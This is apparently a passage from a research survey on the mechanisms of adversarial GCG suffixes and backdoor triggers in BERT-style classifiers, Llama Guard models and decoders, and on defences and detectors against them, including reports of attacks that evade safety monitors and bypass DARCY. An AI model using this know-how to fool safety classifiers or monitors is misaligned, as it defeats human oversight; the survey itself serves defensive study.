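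Model size affects how much the random seed matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Much of the BERT-base variation came from the limited size of the test set. The estimated standard deviation in true performance was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. These results measure accuracy rather than circuits, but they are a reason to repeat a BERT-large experiment with several seeds.

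All these runs started from a single pretrained model of each size, so they don't capture variation from pre-training. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained 25 versions of BERT-base with different initial weights and data orders. They distinguish claims about one set of weights from claims about the training procedure that produced it. Experiments on the original BERT alone can support only claims about its own weights.

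Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, would suit a study of suffixes. A researcher could fine-tune all 25 versions on film reviews, attack each one, restore the early MLP outputs at the suffix positions, and record how much of the attack's effect this removes for each review. The method then repeatedly draws 25 versions and as many reviews as the original set contains, both at random with replacement, and averages the scores each time. The spread of those averages reflects uncertainty from both the models and the reviews.

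The individual scores would be worth reporting alongside the average. An average recovery of 0.7 could mean that every version scores between 0.6 and 0.8, or that 70% of versions depend entirely on the early MLPs and the rest don't use these MLPs at all.

### Neurons that recur

Comparing neurons across separately pretrained models is harder because a neuron's number is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 5 and 900 in a layer, along with their input weights, biases and output weights, would not change what the network computes. Researchers therefore match neurons by their activations.

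Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. They gave each neuron $i$ a score called excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models and $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The barred term is the same correlation after randomly mixing the activations within each layer of model $m$. Subtracting it removes the similarity that would exist even if individual neurons had no special role.

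With a threshold of 0.5, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. If BERT-base were similar, it would have between about 460 and 1,530 universal neurons. That is more than enough for a sparse payload, but 20 neurons picked at random would include fewer than one universal neuron on average.

Payload neurons may be more likely than random ones to recur across models. The most common type of universal neuron responded to a specific word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type were in the first two layers. A single suffix token could activate such a neuron without attention. Universal neurons also tended to be easy to interpret, and the ICML paper reports the same of its payload neurons.

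Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control attention. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium made a head in the next layer attend more to the first token, which weakened the head's output. The neuron changed the head's queries rather than its keys, but it shows that a single MLP neuron can redirect attention, as a payload neuron in BERT would have to.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracked five GPT-2 Small models during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, which was 0.5. The final share was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. The test was easier in one respect, because a neuron needed a match in only one other model at a time rather than a high average across four.

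Silencing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, and silencing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The paper also reports that silencing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, made little difference. That would be remarkable, and it needs replication before anyone relies on the comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues found that matching neurons tended to be at similar depths. Trott found less agreement on position for attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. Trott examined nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their layers varied. In the smallest model, they were usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where these heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

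### One backdoor at three sizes

The effect of model size is easier to study in a family of models pre-trained with the same backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined Gaperon decoders with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. These models have the Latin trigger for French output and a second one for German. For comparison, the study used ten fake triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger.

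The researchers patched the residual stream at each trigger token and layer. In five of the six cases, the trigger representation formed at the last trigger token in early layers. The exception was German in the 1B model, where the representation first appeared at an intermediate token and moved to the last one around layer 12. The researchers suggest that an attention head copied it there. This didn't happen in the larger models.

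The reported range for trigger formation, 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, is therefore a little too narrow. Layer 12 would be within the first quarter only in a network with at least 48 layers, and even the 8B model has just 32.

The researchers also suggest that triggers may form in the first few layers regardless of the network's depth. In the 24B model, they formed in the first four to seven layers. In the 8B model, they had finished forming within 7.5% to 12.5% of the depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. These figures are about as consistent with triggers forming at a fixed proportion of the depth as at a fixed layer.

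The researchers then ranked attention heads by their patching effects. The French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Three to six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten for handling French or German in ordinary text. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average. The strongest heads were mostly in the upper third of the network, which makes overlap more likely, but random sets from that third alone would still share only about 0.3.

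The two triggers used similar heads but weren't equally easy to disrupt. Removing the shared heads impaired German output at all three model sizes but hardly affected French output in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given these models other ways to produce French.

### One encoder, two languages

The components that matter can also change with the input while the weights stay the same. Walkowiak and colleagues looked for sentiment circuits in XLM-RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on Polish and English reviews. In one set of Polish texts, they replaced a noun with a synonym that has the same form in several grammatical cases. In a second Polish set, they used synonyms whose endings change with case. A third set contained English texts with ordinary synonyms.

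The circuits for Polish nouns with changing endings consistently included five heads in the first layer that were missing from the circuits for the other Polish nouns. The researchers found no such inflection-specific components in the English circuit. This makes sense, because English nouns change their endings much less. But the circuits themselves worked poorly once they contained more than 50 edges, as their accuracy shows:

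| Edges kept | Polish, unchanged form | Polish, changing endings | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 93.6% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| 75 | 58.1% | 45.2% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 58.1% | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| 300 | 55.2% | 51.2% | 54.8% |

With two labels, guessing would score about 50%. Walkowiak and colleagues attribute the drop to different texts relying on different edges, so adding an edge can help with some texts and hurt with others. That makes it risky to treat one averaged circuit as the model's mechanism.

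They also report that the circuits for changing endings were the most robust on average under four attacks, but most of that average comes from circuits whose accuracy was already close to chance. For circuits with 50 edges, average accuracy under the four attacks was about 8 points lower than on clean text for changing endings, and 10 points lower for the other two sets. This comparison is rough because the clean and attacked texts were different, but it shows little of the claimed advantage.

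The experiment shows that researchers comparing two classifiers need to use the same reviews and matching controls. Otherwise, a difference between inputs could look like a difference between models.

### Agreement across kinds of model

GCG suffixes have somewhat similar effects across chat models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the vector at the last special token before a chat model's answer with and without a suffix. Across models, the suffixes moved this vector towards similar safety-related concepts, such as disclosing secrets and gaming a preference model. This is a similarity in function, but the measurement comes after the suffix has affected that position, so it doesn't show which neurons or layers formed the signal.

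Claims about location can also be fragile. The workshop version of *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* concluded that refusal is localised at a single site, but a later version concluded that it is distributed across the network.

Most studies that looked for the origin of a trigger's signal found it in early layers, but they disagree about whether MLPs or attention create it. Only the ICML paper traces both steps for adversarial suffixes in encoders. The other encoder studies in this table used backdoors, and the other suffix studies used chat models:

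| Study | Architecture | Trigger | First site of the signal | Route | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* | Four BERT-family encoders | GCG suffix | Early MLPs at suffix positions | Suffix keys to non-suffix positions | Causal patching; no effect sizes in the abstract |
| *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* | BERT encoder | Backdoor | Attention between trigger pieces, layers 1–3 | [CLS] attends to the trigger, layers 7–12 | Weak: attention weights only |
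| Lyu and colleagues | BERT encoders | Backdoor | Not located | Heads that drift to the trigger, mostly in the last three layers | Moderate: removing heads restores some accuracy |
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 decoders | Backdoor | Early MLPs and embeddings | Not traced in detail | Moderate: ablation, but inconclusive patching |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B decoder | Backdoor | Attention in layers 3–7 | Last trigger position, then the final MLP | Strong for one trigger in one model |
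| *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* | Gaperon decoders, three sizes | Backdoor | Usually the last trigger token, early layers | Later heads that also handle output language | Fairly strong: patching at three sizes, but one model family |
| *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* | Chat decoders | GCG suffix | Not located | Suffix to chat-template tokens through attention | Strong for the route: blocking and patching |
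| *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* | Chat models | Adversarial suffix | Not located | Attention sinks at suffix tokens | Moderate to strong: changing the sinks' influence changes attack success in both directions |

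## Does knowing the mechanism help to detect or block such inputs?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports that the adversarial signal forms in early MLPs at the suffix positions and spreads through the attention keys there. If so, a defence could repair those positions in early layers or weaken attention to them. Repairing them in a late layer should fail, because the signal would already have reached the rest of the text.

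A restoring patch can undo an attack, but it requires the exact position of the suffix and a control run with a harmless suffix, and a classifier in use has neither. A defence therefore has to learn a correction that works on any input, including the many texts that contain no suffix.

An early repair should reduce accuracy on clean text only slightly, provided the classifier makes little use of whatever is removed when it reads ordinary reviews. If the payload neurons detect real cues, such as words of disappointment, suppressing them will also make some correct classifications wrong. Tasawong and colleagues found this trade-off when they cancelled the effect of keywords in safety classifiers. They conclude that reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts isn't enough to make it robust, and that training must also promote the features it is supposed to use.

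### Repairing the last twenty positions

He and colleagues trained a small correction for the end of the text in their decoder classifiers. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains a model to label attacked examples correctly, but running GCG for every training example takes a lot of compute. Instead of searching for tokens, latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states directly, which can be done in a few gradient steps.

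The correction itself is a low-rank edit of the residual vector $h$:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are 64 perpendicular directions. $Rh$ gives the vector's components along those directions, and the correction replaces them with $Wh+b$, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, with a single direction $R=(1,0)$, a learned value of 0.5 changes the vector (3, 1) to (0.5, 1).

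The training objective is

$$\min_{R,W,b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\tilde H}\ \ell\big(f(x;\tilde H),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for text $x$ with label $y$, $\tilde H$ is a perturbed set of hidden states close to the true ones, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first term protects accuracy on clean text. For Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, one training step goes as follows:

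1. Run a batch of reviews and save the hidden states at layer 4.
2. In a pruned copy of the classifier, take eight gradient steps that alter those states at the last 20 positions so as to raise the loss.
3. Insert the altered states into the full classifier and add the resulting loss to the loss on the clean reviews.
4. Update the correction at layer 12 and leave all the original weights alone.

The pruned copy makes the second step cheaper. He and colleagues score neuron $j$ of layer $l$ by

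$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a_{t,j}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}}\right|$$

where $a_{t,j}^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. Each term is the size of the effect that attribution patching would predict for setting the activation to zero. The copy keeps the 75% of MLP neurons with the highest scores.

On IMDB reviews, the correction reduced GCG's success rate against Pythia-1.4B from 97% to 26% for suffixes and from 58% to 34% for strings placed 90% of the way through the text. The success rate for prefixes fell from 26% to 24%, too small a difference to be meaningful with 100 test reviews. These figures come from training with an unpruned copy. With the pruned copy, suffixes succeeded 33% of the time. Clean accuracy was 97% without the defence, 96% with the unpruned copy and 94% with the pruned one.

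Two comparisons fit the idea that the signal starts at the suffix and spreads. Correcting the last 20 positions left GCG with 26% success, but correcting only the last token left it with 61%, since attention can bring in the signal from uncorrected suffix tokens. Correcting a late layer also worked much worse than correcting an early or middle one. However, both results would be expected from any perturbation that spreads with depth, so they aren't specific evidence for the role of MLPs or keys.

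Other results fit less well with a sparse payload. In Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate was 94% with a 4-direction correction, 87% with 16 directions, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. If a single direction carried the signal, four should have been enough. The comparison is somewhat biased against the sparse account, though, because training required the correction to handle every perturbation the gradient could find, including many that no string of tokens would produce.

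The "circuit" in the pruned copy also isn't sparse. It contains three quarters of the MLP neurons, which He and colleagues chose by their effect on clean text. The choice of neurons mattered, since GCG succeeded 95% of the time when they removed a random 25% instead, almost as often as with no defence. When they removed the lowest-scoring half, it succeeded 89% of the time. The neurons they kept were mostly in early and middle layers, which agrees loosely with an early origin.

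What this knowledge bought was cheaper training rather than a stronger defence. Here are GCG's success rates on IMDB against the pruned-copy version and against ordinary latent adversarial training, which updates every weight:

| Classifier | No defence | Low-rank correction | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 26% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 33% | 14% |

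The correction trains about 0.01% of the weights on average and needs 29.6% less computation per step. Both methods did badly on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens. GCG succeeded 52% of the time against the correction and 88% against full training. A third method, which trains on actual GCG strings, reduced GCG's success rate to 4%.

### Why this window may not suit BERT

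In these decoders, the last 20 positions include the readout, so a correction there can repair a signal from anywhere in the text. He and colleagues use this to explain why the correction affects strings placed before the end. The causal mask also confines the suffix's influence to a short stretch within those 20 positions.

BERT has neither advantage. By layer 6, "joy" and [CLS] may both have picked up the signal, and a correction at the end of the text can't remove it from them. The correction would have to act in the first layer or two, after the payload forms and before it spreads.

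Correcting the [CLS] vector in layer 11 might also work, but that would be weak evidence for the mechanism, because every attack eventually has to change that vector. It would be more informative to compare corrections to the same end-of-text window after layer 2 and after layer 10. If the ICML circuit is right, the correction after layer 2 should work far better.

### Adapters in guard models

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also place the weakness early in the model. They studied Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, 8-billion-weight decoders that Meta fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. Their evidence for an early origin is thin. Plots of the embeddings show attacked texts some distance from the originals, but texts with different tokens necessarily have different embeddings. When the researchers decoded each layer's hidden state into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe",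 the probabilities for original and attacked texts looked the same through layer 27 of 32 and separated only after that.

Those curves don't prove that the effect starts in the late layers either. Kulumba and colleagues found a backdoor signal that stayed unreadable until the last layer of their decoder, and something similar could be happening here.

The defence adds three parts to the frozen guard. A small network after the embeddings adds a correction to each token's vector:

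$$\tilde x=x+\gamma\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$$

The learned number $\gamma$ starts at or near zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. Another part computes a table $M$ of adjustments from the adapter's features and adds it to the attention scores in some layers. A filter in the first few layers then smooths out rapid variation in the hidden states.

The adjustments to attention act where the ICML paper locates the spread. Each entry of $M$ lies between −1 and 1, so one layer can narrow the gap between two scores by at most 2. If a suffix token scores 3 more than each of four review tokens, the maximum change would reduce its weight from 0.83 to 0.40, which weakens hijacking considerably but does not eliminate it.

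Lv and colleagues trained these parts on only 600 texts, half of them attacked, to reproduce the original guard's output (presumably its output before the attack, since it mislabelled most attacked texts). They then tested 12 attacks. Most of these reword or misspell the text, and GCG is one of the few that add a suffix. The averages here are calculated from the individual results:

| Guard and test set | GCG, before | GCG, after | All 12 attacks, before | All 12 attacks, after | Clean text, after |
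|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 18% | 98% | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 12% | 90% | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, AdvBench | 25% | 100% | 22% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 28% | 84% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, XSTest | 18% | 93% | 15% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, AdvBench | 6% | 70% | 1% | 78% | 94% |

The gains are large, though less uniform than the paper's headline figure, a rise from 5% or less to about 95%. Accuracy on clean text started at 100% in every case. For Llama Guard 3 this may be an artefact, because the researchers trusted a label only when three verdicts agreed, and one of those was Llama Guard 3's own. After the change, roughly one clean text in 12 to 17 is misclassified, which is a high error rate for a filter that mostly receives harmless text.

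One experiment tested the guard with the embedding correction but without the attention adjustments. On BeaverTails, the correction raised the share of GCG texts labelled correctly from 18% to 72%. Adding the attention adjustments in every fifth layer raised it to 94%, but lowered accuracy on clean texts from 94% to 92%. Both stages seem to contribute, with most of the improvement coming from the embedding correction.

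This is still weak support for an MLP payload. The embedding correction acts before the first MLP and processes one token at a time, so it could be learning to reduce the influence of unusual tokens. The same adapters also raised accuracy from 0% to 96% on an attack that swaps words for synonyms and has no suffix positions. This suggests that the adapters repair damaged text in general rather than block one circuit.

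### Detectors that read internal signals

A detector only has to flag inputs that make the network respond abnormally. A person or a slower model can then look at the text, so the detector doesn't need to repair anything.

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built one for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. It ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the text's final-layer representation moves:

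$$s_k=1-\frac{e\cdot\tilde e_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\tilde e_k\rVert}$$

Here $e$ is the average of the final hidden states for the full text, and $\tilde e_k$ is the same average with word $k$ masked. A small recurrent network then takes the sequence of scores $s_k$ and classifies the text as attacked or ordinary. The average score was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones.

Tuck and Verma tested it on IMDB, Yelp and AG News with three attacks that change existing words or letters. Accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. Five combinations were below the 85% the paper claims, all with BERT-Attack, which uses a BERT model to suggest replacement words that fit the context.

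Even a detector with 88.5% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms where attacks are rare. If one text in 100 is adversarial and the detector errs equally often on adversarial and normal texts, only about 7% of the texts it flags will be real attacks.

The detector also partly learned features specific to the attacks in its training data. After training on character edits alone, its F1 score was 94% on new character edits but 65% on BERT-Attack. It transferred better between datasets and between the two models, at 83% to 88%. In 2024, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* reported the same weakness in detectors for chat models. It used 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods to train probes on activations at the prompt tokens. The probes accurately distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts but transferred poorly to attack methods they weren't trained on.

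One way to detect a suffix is to mask one token at a time and measure how much the representation changes. The change should be large if a neuron detects the combination of tokens, but small if each token contributes separately. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps predict which suffixes this detector would miss, and the prediction could be tested directly with GCG suffixes on BERT.

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of adversarial text in attention maps from BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and several relatives in *The Shape of Vulnerability*. They treated tokens that attend strongly to each other as close together, and gradually raised the maximum distance at which two tokens count as connected. Loops of tokens appear at one distance and fill in at a larger one, and the difference between the two distances is the loop's persistence. In the middle layer, loops had lower persistence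 when the text began with an adversarial prefix.

The differences were small. On Yelp reviews with prefixes meant to make a chat model underperform, a standard measure of the distance between two such sets of loops was 0.0035 for BERT and 0.0052 for RoBERTa. On programming tasks preceded by malicious instructions, it was 0.0048 for BERT, 0.0061 for RoBERTa, and 0.0092 for CodeBERT, a version trained on program code. Tsai and colleagues interpret the change as a simplification of attention, but the number of loops also peaked higher with the Yelp prefixes, which fits that interpretation poorly.

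The study used 20 to 50 texts per condition and reports no detection accuracy. For the reviews, it compared texts with a prefix to texts without one, and adding any tokens changes an attention map, whatever their meaning. The prefixes were also readable English, and the study doesn't report that they changed any BERT model's classification. It may therefore have measured the effect of a longer text rather than of an attack.

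Neither detector reads early MLP activations, the place where the ICML paper finds the payload.

### Decoys for the attacker

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le et al., 2020) proposes an older defence in which the defender chooses in advance where attacks will leave a trace, rather than having to find where natural attacks leave one. The defender picks a few trapdoor words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for "positive", adds them to training examples with other labels, and trains the classifier to answer "positive" whenever they occur. This gives the classifier a backdoor that the defender controls. A search for a universal trigger should then lead to the trapdoors, because they are the easiest way to change the label. The defender trains a second classifier to recognise the pattern they produce in the last layer's output.

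The idea depends on the search taking the bait. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later reported universal triggers that get past the detector.

### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to most of these results is that any change to a network's weights can break a suffix optimised against the old weights, without making another suffix harder to find. Testing a defence properly requires a new search that takes the defence into account, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

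Le and colleagues ran fresh trigger searches against DARCY, including some by attackers who knew about the trapdoors. Among the newer studies, only He and colleagues met part of this standard. They ran GCG against the complete defended classifier, with gradients passing through the correction. But the search lasted ten rounds and changed one token per round, so 26% is closer to a minimum than a reliable estimate of the remaining risk. They acknowledge that they did not test stronger attacks, with more computation or with knowledge of the window and layer. Lv and colleagues report no attack optimised against their adapters, and Tuck and Verma report none against their defence in the conference version of their paper. Tsai and colleagues have no finished detector to attack.

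An adaptive attack would test the mechanism as well as the defence. If GCG converges on the same few neurons because they offer the only easy way to produce the wrong label, blocking them should make new suffixes longer, slower to find or less successful. If a new search succeeds just as quickly through other neurons, the circuit shows only which neurons GCG tends to exploit in an undefended classifier.
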